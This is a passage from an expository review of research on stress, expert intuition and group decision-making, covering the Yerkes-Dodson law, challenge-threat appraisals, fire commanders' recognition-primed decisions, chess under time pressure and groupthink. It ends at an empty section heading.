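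Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, trained 40 mice to enter a white box instead of a black one. A mouse that started to enter the black box received an electric shock. Each mouse had ten trials every morning until it went three days without a mistake. Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock and made the task easier or harder by changing how much the boxes differed in brightness.

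| Task | Shock strengths tried | Mice per strength | Strength with fastest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5, from 135 to 420 units | 4 | 420 |
| Medium | 3, from about 125 to 500 units | 4 | About 300 |
| Hard | 4, from 135 to 420 units | 2 | 195 |

Yerkes and Dodson had expected stronger shocks to speed up learning until the shocks became harmful. Results on the easy task roughly matched this expectation. An inverted U appeared only on the medium and hard tasks, and each point on the hard task's curve represents just two mice. Yerkes and Dodson admitted that they might have missed the best shock strength for the medium task because they had tried only three.

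Even with more mice, the experiment would only weakly support a general law of human performance. It measured how fast an animal formed a habit, whereas an expert mostly uses skills learned long ago. The shock also punished mistakes, so a stronger shock gave the mouse more reason to choose carefully. It presumably also increased arousal, but nobody measured that. Teigen (1994), in *Yerkes-Dodson*, traces how the law, which originally related the strength of a stimulus to the formation of a habit, changed after 1908.

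As a law about arousal, the curve is also hard to disprove. Unless researchers specify the peak in advance, they can explain any improvement under pressure by saying the person was below the peak, and any decline by saying the person was above it. In its simplest form, though, the curve makes one definite prediction, that two equally skilled people with the same arousal should do the same task equally well.

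### Equal arousal, opposite appraisals

The biopsychosocial model, which the psychologists Blascovich and Tomaka set out in 1996, makes a different prediction. It applies when people must act to reach a goal that matters to them, such as in an exam or a match. They weigh the demands of the task, including its danger and uncertainty, against their resources, including skill and support from others, and may do so unconsciously. This judgment is a challenge appraisal if they think their resources match or exceed the demands, and a threat appraisal if they think their resources fall short. The two are ends of a continuous scale, so a person can be slightly or strongly threatened.

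According to the model, the heart beats faster and harder in both states. In a challenge state, adrenaline widens the blood vessels, so the heart pumps more blood per minute (the cardiac output). In a threat state, the slower cortisol response also begins, the vessels stay as they were or narrow, and cardiac output changes little. Researchers calculate how strongly the vessels resist the flow of blood:

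resistance = average blood pressure ÷ cardiac output

Suppose that two equally experienced interpreters, Ana and Ben, are about to go live at a televised summit. Both rate the demands at 5 out of 6, but Ana rates her resources at 6 and Ben rates his at 3. With invented but realistic figures, their bodies might respond like this:

| Measure | Both at rest | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources minus demands | – | +1 | −2 |
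| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Cardiac output (litres per minute) | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | 90 | 95 | 110 |
| Resistance | 18 | 13.6 | 22 |

Heart rate alone would not show that Ana and Ben are in different states. According to the model, Ana should interpret better than Ben. To test such predictions, researchers often combine the changes in cardiac output and resistance into a challenge-threat index, on which a higher score means more challenge.

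Real people are seldom as evenly matched as these two. People who rate their resources highly are often more skilled, so they would do better even if the appraisal had no effect. The appraisal also matches the bodily pattern less closely than the model implies. Hase, O'Brien and colleagues, in *The relationship between challenge and threat states and performance*, found only three studies that reported the correlation between a combined bodily index and people's own ratings. Two found correlations of about 0.2. The third found 0.32 on a baseline test and −0.11 on a test under pressure, when the match should have mattered most.

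### How well appraisal predicts performance

Of the 38 studies that Hase and colleagues reviewed, 28 found that people in a challenge state performed better, at least under some conditions. Nine found no significant effect, and one found that people in a threat state performed better. Only six studies tried to put people into one state or the other, and four of those found better performance in the challenge state.

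Behnke and Kaczmarek estimated the size of the benefit, which a count of significant results cannot show, in a 2018 meta-analysis of 19 studies with 1,045 participants. It is reprinted in Behnke's 2020 doctoral thesis on competitive video gaming, *Psychofizjologiczny Model Wyzwania i Zagrożenia w E-sporcie*. The challenge-threat index correlated with performance at 0.21. The correlation fell to 0.17 without an outlying result, and fell again to 0.10 when they used trim-and-fill, a method that estimates from the pattern of published results how many unfavourable studies are missing and adds them back.

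Behnke and Kaczmarek also found a correlation of 0.24 between bodily state and performance in studies that only measured people's states, but 0.03 in studies that tried to change them. We would expect this gap if skilled people tend to feel challenged and their skill mostly explains their performance. The gap doesn't prove this, because 0.03 is still a correlation between state and performance, not the effect of the manipulation. Behnke and Kaczmarek suggest that the manipulations may have interfered with people's natural appraisals.

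*The Effects of Challenge and Threat States on Performance Outcomes* (Hase, Nietschke and colleagues, 2025) pooled 62 mostly newer studies with 7,418 participants. People's own appraisals correlated with performance at 0.16 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.21), and the bodily index correlated at 0.10. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.16 means that, of two people chosen at random, the one who sees the task more as a challenge does better about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

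The relationship may also differ between settings. The researchers expect the true correlation for people's own appraisals in a new setting to lie between −0.13 and 0.43, so threatened people could sometimes do better. That range is doubtful because the researchers attribute almost all the variation between results to chance, yet conclude that the true effects differ.

Some early results have not held up. In 2004, Blascovich and colleagues measured the index in 27 student athletes during a speech about their sport and found that it correlated at 0.46 with their batting over the following season. Jewiss and colleagues failed to find such a link in 38 cricketers in 2024. In another experiment, all ten young cricketers given challenge instructions succeeded at a batting task, compared with one of the ten given threat instructions. Challenge instructions typically tell people that they can meet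 the challenge, while threat instructions tell them that they may well fail to improve. A difference between the groups could therefore mean that encouragement helps, that discouragement harms, or both.

### Reinterpreting a pounding heart

People who cannot reduce the demands of a task may still be able to change how they interpret their arousal. In a 2010 experiment, Jamieson and colleagues told students answering questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, that anxiety does not harm scores and may improve them. They asked students who felt anxious to remind themselves that their arousal "could be helping" them do well. Bosshard and Gomez report in *Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress-is-enhancing mindset interventions on task performance* (2024) that these students did better than a control group in mathematics but not on the verbal questions.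 The mathematics result came from only 28 students.

Bosshard and Gomez pooled 44 effects from randomised trials of this method and of a related one that teaches people to see stress in general as useful. Random assignment should roughly balance differences in skill between the groups.

| Trials | Number of effects | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44 | 0.23 |
| Reinterpreting arousal only | 33 | 0.22 |
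| Seeing stress as useful only | 6 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Either method with other training | 5 | 0.45 |
| Written mental tasks | 30 | 0.20 |
| Performing in public | 14 | 0.34 |

The average person who received the instructions did better than about 59% of the control group (*d* = 0.23). That is a worthwhile gain from a few minutes of reading, but the individual results were very mixed. An experiment with 496 people found no effect on intelligence tests, and two other studies found worse performance, one on reading span (a test of working memory) and one on mathematics. Combined programmes had a larger effect, but this may come from their other training, which included imagery and physical exercise.

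It is also unclear how the method works, and any improvement in performance may have little to do with wider blood vessels. Bosshard and Gomez cite an earlier meta-analysis in which the two methods slightly improved how people experienced stress but had no significant effect on their bodies. In a separate meta-analysis, *The efficacy of stress reappraisal interventions on stress responsivity*, the average benefit fell from 0.43 to 0.20 after a trim-and-fill correction, and the corrected interval just included zero (−0.01 to 0.42).

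The "synergistic mindsets" programme developed by Yeager and colleagues (2022) teaches people that stress can be useful and that they can develop their abilities. In one of the more rigorous tests, Behnke and colleagues adapted it for 300 competitive video gamers and registered their methods in advance. After two weeks of training and practice, they found no relationship between the players' challenge or threat states and their performance. The study was larger and less open to selective reporting than most of the favourable ones, though one null result in gamers does not show that the programme fails elsewhere.

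### Demands worth meeting and demands in the way

Organisational psychologists use "challenge" in a second sense. Challenge stressors, such as responsibility or a full workload, are demands that people tend to see as worth meeting because they bring achievement or growth. Hindrance stressors, such as office politics or needless paperwork, obstruct work without bringing either benefit. This classification is based on the source of a demand, while challenge and threat appraisals depend on whether a person feels able to meet it, so an employee may see a large project as an opportunity and still feel threatened by it.

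Researchers usually count time pressure as a challenge stressor, but it matters why time is short. If an auditor has ten days for eight days of work but spends four of the ten waiting for permission to open the files, a hindrance has created time pressure even though the deadline has not changed. A manager could remove that pressure by granting access sooner, without changing the deadline or training the auditor to reinterpret physical signs of stress.

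If employees with more challenge stressors perform better, it may be because managers give demanding work to their best people, so the correlation does not prove that the stressors help.

### Creative work and practised skills

A moderate deadline may help creative work by getting people to start and to stop polishing, but it may also cut short the search for less obvious ideas. The closest evidence so far comes from tasks that were not creative. In Payne's study, students choosing among given gambles mainly worked faster when they had 25 seconds. In ALQahtani's, residents diagnosing clinical cases thought of fewer possible diagnoses under time pressure. A mild limit may therefore do little harm if people can meet it by working faster, but more if they meet it by considering less.

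Studies of challenge and stress offer only indirect evidence about what a shorter deadline would do. In one, a higher challenge-threat index was associated with slightly better scores (*r* = 0.17) on a test in which people look for a word that links several others. In another, people had to think of unusual uses for objects, and the effect of teaching them that stress is useful depended on the feedback they received during the task.

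Pressure can also harm practised skills through choking, which means performing worse than one's skill allows because the result matters. One explanation is that a golfer who normally putts without thinking begins to monitor each part of the movement and disrupts it. Another is that worry takes up attention that the task needs. Hase and colleagues describe studies that give some support to both. Cyclists in a challenge state paid less attention to themselves and their movements during a sprint under pressure, and experienced footballers in a challenge state controlled their gaze better. These studies had 35 and 42 participants, and neither shows that the change in attention caused better performance.

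The golfer may do better by not examining each step, but someone checking a safety argument has to examine each one. Worry could still make the checker lose track of the argument, but trusting a practised routine would help only if the routine suited the case.

### Challenge and the quality of arguments

Most of this research used tasks with a score or a correct answer. The 2025 meta-analysis excluded studies without an objective measure of performance, and its two most common tasks were mathematics and video games. The average participant was about 22 years old. Confidence may affect work differently when there is no such score, as when someone has to interpret an ambiguous audit.

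In the first experiment in *Challenge and threat motivation* (Fonseca, Blascovich and Garcia-Marques, 2014), 52 students played a game in which they judged which of two shapes was larger. An easy version was intended to produce challenge and a hard version to produce threat. The students then read either strong or weak arguments against restricting industry to reduce acid rain. The quality of the arguments made no difference to how far the challenged students changed their minds. A second experiment found the same effect with an observer present.

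The challenged students did not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have ample resources think more superficially because they see no need to think harder. They cite an earlier experiment in which students threatened by the prospect of singing the American national anthem on camera remembered more words from a list, and spotted more words that had not been on it, than students who expected only to read the anthem aloud.

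The evidence is too weak to recommend making reviewers feel threatened. The first experiment had about 13 students in each of its four groups, and the difference in how able they felt to handle the game just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). An easy game may also have led students to put in less effort without making them feel challenged in the usual sense. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that a state that improves performance at darts or arithmetic must also help people weigh arguments.

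Reinterpreting arousal would probably help the auditors in the ten-day example most before they present their findings to the chief executive, since the average effect was larger for public performance. It would help less, and might mislead, if an auditor felt threatened because ten days really was too short to explain the odd results. That auditor's appraisal would be accurate, and the leaders would need to hear it before they voted.

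## When fast expert intuition can be trusted

A practised routine helps when a new case resembles those in which the person learned it. Fire commanders, who may have less than a minute to choose how to attack a fire, rely heavily on noticing such resemblances. The psychologist Gary Klein based an influential account of fast expert judgment on interviews with these commanders.

### How fire commanders choose

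Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The researchers then went back over it and asked about every decision point, meaning a moment when the officer could have acted differently. The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points, and the officers estimated they had spent less than a minute on about 78% of them.

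The officers had usually recognised a familiar kind of situation and known what to do. They seldom felt that they had made a choice, though the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices between options.

| How the officer chose | Most incidents | Oil pumping station fire | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and its usual action | 117 (87%) | 10 (45%) | 127 (81%) |
| Compared options | 10 (7%) | 8 (36%) | 18 (12%) |
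| Worked out a new option | 7 (5%) | 4 (18%) | 11 (7%) |

The fire at the oil pumping station lasted almost a week, and the local crews had never dealt with anything like it. They relied much less on recognition and compared options more, although they also had more time and made many of the decisions in groups.

Klein and his co-authors developed the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. The commander first recognises the situation as typical of a kind they know. They then know which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next and how people usually respond. They imagine carrying out the first action that comes to mind. If they foresee no problem, they go ahead; otherwise they adjust the action or move on to the next one.

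In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign at a highway overpass. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined his crew turning her over to attach it, saw that this would endanger everyone and rejected the harness. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which fastens from behind, and ordered it, all in less than a minute. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope would have worked better. He had not thought of it because fire crews no longer treated rope as a main rescue tool.

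The lexicographic rule and elimination by aspects, described earlier, both compare a set of options. A commander making a recognition-primed decision considers one option at a time and so always has an action ready. This method depends on the first idea being good. According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a short summary on his website, the model's most critical claim is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first. To an observer, a commander who acts on the first idea may look much like a doctor guilty of premature closure. They differ in whether experience has made the first idea reliable and whether they notice when it does not fit.

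Another officer did notice that something was wrong after he led his crew into a burning house. They aimed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire, but it had little effect, and the room was very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues suggest that the heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect did not match the pattern he knew from other house fires.

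### What the interviews leave uncertain

Officers may have forgotten options they briefly considered and dismissed, and 11 of the 32 incidents had happened at least three years before the interview. The researchers tried to limit confirmation bias by asking first about deliberate comparisons and turning to other explanations only when an officer could not describe one. Their finding also contradicted what they had expected.

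But the 81% figure depends on what counts as a decision. When officers could not think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested an option themselves. If the only alternative was foolish, there was little to decide, and counting such moments as decisions raises the share made by recognition. The researchers also did not formally test whether two people would classify the same decision the same way, and they largely inferred the time pressure from the timeline.

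More importantly, Klein and colleagues did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct. They chose officers by rank and experience, which usually go with skill but do not guarantee it. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, reserve the word "expertise" for knowledge that repeatedly leads to superior performance. They point out that an astrologer can reason fluently and consistently from the stars and still get every prediction wrong. The interviews describe well how experienced people decide quickly, but establishing when those decisions are good requires other evidence.

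### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Klein spent years studying when expert intuition can be trusted with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) starts from Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information provides the answer. A nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

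If intuition is recognition, experts need cues to recognise. The first condition for skill is therefore environment validity, which is how reliably the cues available in a field predict its outcomes. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, but public information can hardly predict whether a share will rise, because traders would already have acted on it and changed the price. The cues need not make outcomes certain. A good poker player still loses many hands, but skill reliably improves the odds.

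The second condition is a chance to learn the cues through long practice with rapid and clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, the nurses identified cues that were not yet in the medical literature, and a few of these were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses had learned the cues by seeing many sick babies and soon finding out which ones had infections.

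Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands, so he gave patients the disease and his hunches seemed to be correct.

People also have intuitions when neither condition holds. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The wrong answer comes to mind as easily as a right one would, and people can't tell from how it feels that it is wrong.

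Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right because it depends largely on how well the pieces of information agree with one another. Several weak reports that repeat the same claim can make a person very sure. Larrick and Feiler note that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he could foresee how each would perform, and he still felt this after results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

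Kahneman and Klein conclude that whether to trust an intuition should be judged by examining the field and the person's history of feedback in it. Their argument is strongest for ruling intuitions out. If the cues are useless or there is no feedback, a correct hunch can only be luck. Useful cues and feedback do not guarantee skill, since people also differ in talent and in how they practise. These conditions are also hard to check in a new field, and nobody has yet had clear feedback on a long series of judgments about alignment evidence.

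### Which professions meet the conditions

In a 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein describe, James Shanteau found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, grain inspectors, accountants and chess masters, among others. He found that experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Predictable outcomes and good feedback were among the features that distinguished the first group's work. Experts also did better when what they were judging stayed the same during the judgment.

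Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting, published in 2005, is the best-known example of expert judgment failing. Highly educated specialists were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein infer that the task itself is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to foresee.

Experts' failure at a task doesn't prove that the task lacks valid cues, because people can also overlook cues that do exist. Baseball scouts had plenty of opportunity to learn which players would succeed, yet they often ignored important statistics and gave too much weight to a player's appearance. Testing whether a formula does better with the same kind of information can help tell the two explanations apart. A meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, found that formulas were more accurate than human judges in 63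 studies and less accurate in 8, with no difference in the other 65. In many of these tasks, the judges had evidently failed to use some of the valid information available.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, one of professions where experts perform well and one of professions where they perform poorly. Kahneman and Klein think professionals usually have real skill in some tasks of their job and little in others, which they call fractionated expertise.

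| Profession | Task with better grounds for skill | Task with weaker grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Checking money owed by customers | Spotting signs of fraud |
| Weather forecaster | Predicting temperature and rain | Predicting hail |
| Financial analyst | Judging a firm's commercial prospects | Judging whether its shares are underpriced |
| Firefighter | Fighting a house fire | Fighting a skyscraper fire after unexpected damage to its heat shielding |

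The analyst can easily miss where their competence ends, because they use the same knowledge of the firm for both tasks and success at one builds confidence that carries over to the other. Kahneman and Klein think that engineers and others who work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes are better at recognising this limit.

Expert skill can depend on how the evidence is presented. In an experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, physicians diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of all its visible features, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainee doctors did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, probably because it disrupted their usual way of picking out the features that mattered. Experts who normally examine cases directly may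 therefore judge less well when a deadline leaves them time only for someone else's summary.

### The ceiling set by predictability

The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, puts a number on how much the environment limits a judge. In its simplest form,

accuracy = knowledge × predictability × consistency

Accuracy is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. Predictability is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the available cues, which makes it a measure of environment validity. Consistency is how closely the judge's own answers follow a fixed weighting of the cues, and knowledge is how well that weighting agrees with the best one. (The full equation adds a term for valid patterns that no weighted sum captures, which these examples set to zero.)

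| Knowledge | Consistency | Accuracy if predictability is 0.9 | Accuracy if predictability is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The judge in the first row has the same skill in both environments. If scores follow bell curves, this judge ranks two random cases correctly about 72% of the time in the predictable environment and 59% of the time in the unpredictable one. Guessing would give 50% in either. A perfect judge in the unpredictable environment does slightly worse than the mediocre judge in the third row in the predictable one. More training cannot make anyone more accurate than a perfect judge in the same environment, but a new test that adds a valid cue can raise that limit.

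The second row helps explain why formulas do so well. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied the judgments of 29 clinicians who had used personality tests to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that imitated how they used the test scores. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used only the clinician's own way of weighing the scores, but applied it consistently.

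If time pressure lowered the first judge's consistency from 0.8 to 0.6, accuracy would fall from 0.65 to 0.49 in the predictable environment and from 0.29 to 0.22 in the unpredictable one. Accuracy falls by about a quarter in both, but the absolute drop is larger in the predictable environment because accuracy started higher there. A judge's accuracy can therefore drop only slightly under pressure because it was low to begin with.

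### Chess against the clock

Chess meets both conditions unusually well, since positions contain valid cues and players soon learn whether they won. Ratings also measure skill objectively. If strong players rely mainly on recognition, which is fast, a shorter time limit should harm them less than it harms weaker players. If they owe their strength to searching through possible moves, a shorter limit should harm them at least as much.

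Early evidence from chess favoured recognition over look-ahead search as the basis of expert skill. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) found that strict time limits did little harm to expert play. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon studied a top grandmaster who had little time to look ahead because he was playing about six other grandmasters at once. They reported that his rated skill was only slightly lower than in tournaments.

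"Slightly" is open to dispute. The player was Garry Kasparov, and the drop was about 100 rating points. Under the standard rating formula, Kasparov at tournament strength would have scored about 64% against a player rated 100 points lower. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) note in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* that such a drop would have taken him from first in the world to around tenth.

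Van Harreveld and colleagues also tested the idea with chess games from an online server and from world championship matches. In both, skill differences predicted results less well as time limits tightened. They conclude that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. This is evidence against the view that expert skill is purely recognition, but results could also become less predictable because haste adds random mistakes on both sides.

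Fast games do not eliminate search either. Researchers had argued that recognition must explain skill in both speed and standard chess, because people who are good at speed chess are also good at standard chess, and speed chess leaves no time to calculate. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes the claim about time and reports that stronger players calculate more accurately.

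*Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 25,000 moves from just two positions that had come up in thousands of online games. In one, a chess engine chose the same move after a shallow search as after a deep one. In the other, the deep search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players with more time chose better moves only in the second position. Weaker players gained the most, while stronger ones already chose fairly good moves in one-minute games. This supports the idea that expertise protects against time pressure, although strong players had less room to improve, and players had chosen their own time limits.

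Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured how much worse online players' moves were than a chess engine's best, in hundredths of a pawn. The average loss per move was 60 when players had more than half their time left and 136 when they had less than 5%. Some of that difference arises because players short of time also tend to face different positions. To isolate the effect of the clock, Dziwniel and Lu trained a model to imitate human moves and gave it the same positions with different clock readings. Players who were nearly out of time blundered on 11.6% of moves. In those positions, the model blundered on 11.4% of moves with the true clock reading and 9.0% with a reading that showed plenty of time. By this estimate, the shortage of time accounts for about a fifth of the blunders. Because the estimate comes from a model that imitates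 players, it is weaker evidence than an experiment that gave real players more time.

Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* reports a study in which difficulty also mattered more than time pressure. Time pressure had almost no effect on error rates until players had less than 10 seconds for a move. This is compatible with Dziwniel and Lu's result, since their players averaged only 1.2 seconds per move when they were nearly out of time.

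Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analysed more than 80,000 moves by professional chess players of about grandmaster strength, in games that gave them hours to think. They left out the opening moves that players memorise. Faster moves were better, probably because, as in the drift-diffusion model, unclear positions take longer to decide. But among moves that took equally long, those made with less time remaining were worse.

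Time pressure can change an expert's willingness to take risks as well as the quality of their decisions. In *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess*, Carow and Witzig (2024) studied six World Cups in which tied players went on to faster games. They called a move risky if its consequences depended heavily on the opponent's reply. With less time, players chose safer moves. Players also took more risks after a mistake or in a losing position, roughly as the reflection effect would predict, though this second finding is only a correlation.

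Part of expertise in chess may be knowing when not to play the first move that comes to mind. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 12 million online games and found that players thought longer in positions where a deeper search would improve their choice. Stronger players matched their thinking time to this benefit more closely than weaker players. A very short time limit removes much of the advantage of this skill, because a player who recognises that a position needs thought has no time for it.

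## Groupthink and other changes in groups under pressure

Hospital boards, cabinets and flight crews make decisions as groups. A group should make fewer mistakes than one person, since one member may notice what another has missed. It loses that advantage if members hide their doubts, defer to the leader or never mention what only they know. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale University, gave the best-known account of such failures in the early 1970s.

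### Janis's model

Janis used "groupthink" to describe poor group decisions that result when members put agreement ahead of critical appraisal. He developed the idea from American government decisions that had ended badly, such as the 1961 invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. In his model, certain conditions make members seek agreement, which produces recognisable symptoms. These symptoms lead to a defective way of deciding, which makes a bad outcome more likely.

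The 1982 version has seven conditions. One is cohesion, meaning that members value one another and their place in the group. Four are faults in how the group works: it is insulated from outsiders, its leader promotes a preferred option, it has no methodical procedure for deciding, and its members think alike. The other two are low self-esteem, for instance after a recent failure, and stress from an outside threat. Janis thought cohesion was the most important condition, but not enough by itself. Members, he suggested, relieve the stress of a hard decision by suppressing criticism.

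| Type of symptom | What members do |
|---|---|
| Overestimating the group | Feel invulnerable; never question the group's morality |
| Closed-mindedness | Explain away warnings; stereotype opponents |
| Pressure to agree | Censor themselves; take silence for agreement; press dissenters to conform; act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group |

A group with these symptoms considers few alternatives and does not think through its objectives. It neglects the risks of its favourite option and never reconsiders options it rejected. It searches poorly for information and favours what supports its choice. It also makes no back-up plan because, as The Psychologist explains, members are too confident of success to consider what might go wrong.

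### Conformity, groupthink and justified agreement

Ordinary conformity means changing an answer or opinion to match other people's. It can happen among strangers and over trivial matters, such as what to order at a restaurant. Groupthink is a pattern in how a whole group makes decisions, and conformity is only part of it.

Members of a group showing groupthink may believe the view they express, or they may privately doubt it. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes McCauley's reanalysis of six decisions that showed groupthink. In two of them, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War, some advisers agreed in public while doubting in private. In the other four, members had come to believe the group's view. A secret ballot might reveal private doubts, but it would not reveal a problem when members believe the group's view.

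Agreement can also be justified. Suppose that five reviewers each have a 70% chance of judging a system correctly. If they judge independently and all agree, they are right about 99% of the time. If four of them follow the first to speak, all five always agree but are right only 70% of the time. An outsider can't tell these two kinds of unanimous verdict apart without knowing what each reviewer thought before hearing the others.

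### Evidence from historical cases

The theory of groupthink became popular long before researchers had tested it much. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, reported fewer than two dozen studies of it. Many of these were case studies, and Janis had selected his cases by their outcome. He started with four fiascoes and compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and later added the Watergate cover-up.

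Researchers using this method can mistake a common feature of groups for a cause of failure. McCauley reanalysed Janis's cases, counting the missile crisis as two decisions, and found that all eight decisions, including the two that Janis considered well made, came from cohesive groups. Cohesion therefore could not explain why the other six went wrong. The best predictors of failure were insulation, a leader who promoted an option, and members who thought alike.

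In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues compared ten cases with descriptions of ideal types of good and bad group decisions. Their results agreed with Janis about which of his original cases involved groupthink. Faults in how the group worked were strongly linked to seeking agreement, while cohesion and a threatening situation were only weakly linked to it. The failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran did not fit the groupthink pattern, so a group can fail badly without it.

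One study supports the last step in Janis's theory. Herek, Janis and Huth rated how American presidents and their advisers had handled 19 international crises, and found that outcomes were worse when the decision process had more defects. However, historians who know that a decision failed may describe the process less favourably. The historical record can also change. In 1998, Roderick Kramer used newer evidence to argue that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had consulted outsiders more than Janis believed, and had relied more on their own views than on any group consensus.

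Researchers disagree about whether time pressure contributes to groupthink. After studying the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, Moorhead and colleagues proposed giving time pressure a larger role in the groupthink model. Esser and Lindoerfer coded 88 statements from the official report on the accident and found that twice as many indicated groupthink as indicated its absence. The ratio rose during the last 24 hours before launch. But neither McCauley nor Tetlock and colleagues found that time pressure predicted groupthink. Their studies covered only eight and ten cases, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

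### Laboratory tests

Experimenters can create one of Janis's conditions in some groups and not in others. Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies, each testing only part of the model.

| Condition | Historical cases | Laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Did not predict groupthink | Weak, mixed or no support in seven studies |
| Insulation | Among the best predictors | Mixed results in one study |
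| Leader promotes an option | Among the best predictors | Support in four studies, mixed results in one |
| No methodical procedure | Predicted groupthink when combined with other faults | Some support in three studies, none in one |
| Members think alike | Among the best predictors | Not tested |
| Stress from threat | Weak link | Partial support |

The results for leadership are the most consistent. In Leana's 1985 experiment, groups had to recommend the order in which a company should lay off six employees. When leaders stated their preferred solution early, the groups discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's, even though members privately agreed with it less. Members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of what Janis predicted.

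In 1992, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues tested how threat affects group decisions. They told some groups that a camera would record them and that training classes would watch the recording if they did badly. Cohesive groups made poor decisions under this threat, as Janis would predict. But groups with neither cohesion nor threat also did badly, which his model does not explain. In a further experiment, threatened groups made better decisions when the researchers gave them an excuse for possible failure. Fear of looking incompetent may therefore have caused much of the harm.

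### Groupthink without Janis's conditions

Most studies have found some symptoms of groupthink but not all eight. Aldag and Fuller argued in 1993 that such results count against the theory. Esser and Lindoerfer instead compared groupthink to a medical syndrome, which a doctor can diagnose without seeing every symptom. The syndrome version is more realistic but harder to disprove, because almost any bad decision will involve a few of the symptoms.

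The symptoms are also hard to measure. One commercial questionnaire has five questions for each symptom, and people's answers to the five should broadly agree. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, the eight sets of questions scored between 0.02 and 0.46.

In 2005, Robert Baron offered another explanation for the mixed results. He argued that the symptoms are common in many kinds of group and do not need Janis's conditions, which often do not make them worse. In his model, groupthink arises when members identify with the group, the group has clear norms and members doubt their own ability to judge. This could explain why making laboratory groups more cohesive had so little effect, but it fits less well with the leadership experiments, in which one of Janis's conditions did matter. If Baron is right, a committee of near-strangers with a neutral chair may still show groupthink, especially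 when it has to judge something new and nobody feels competent.

Some symptoms of groupthink may not be harmful. In a 1999 study of work teams, Choi and Kim found that a belief in the group's moral superiority, which Janis counted as a symptom, was associated with less agreement-seeking and better performance. The belief may not have caused the better performance, since better teams may think more highly of themselves.

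### Facts that only one member knows

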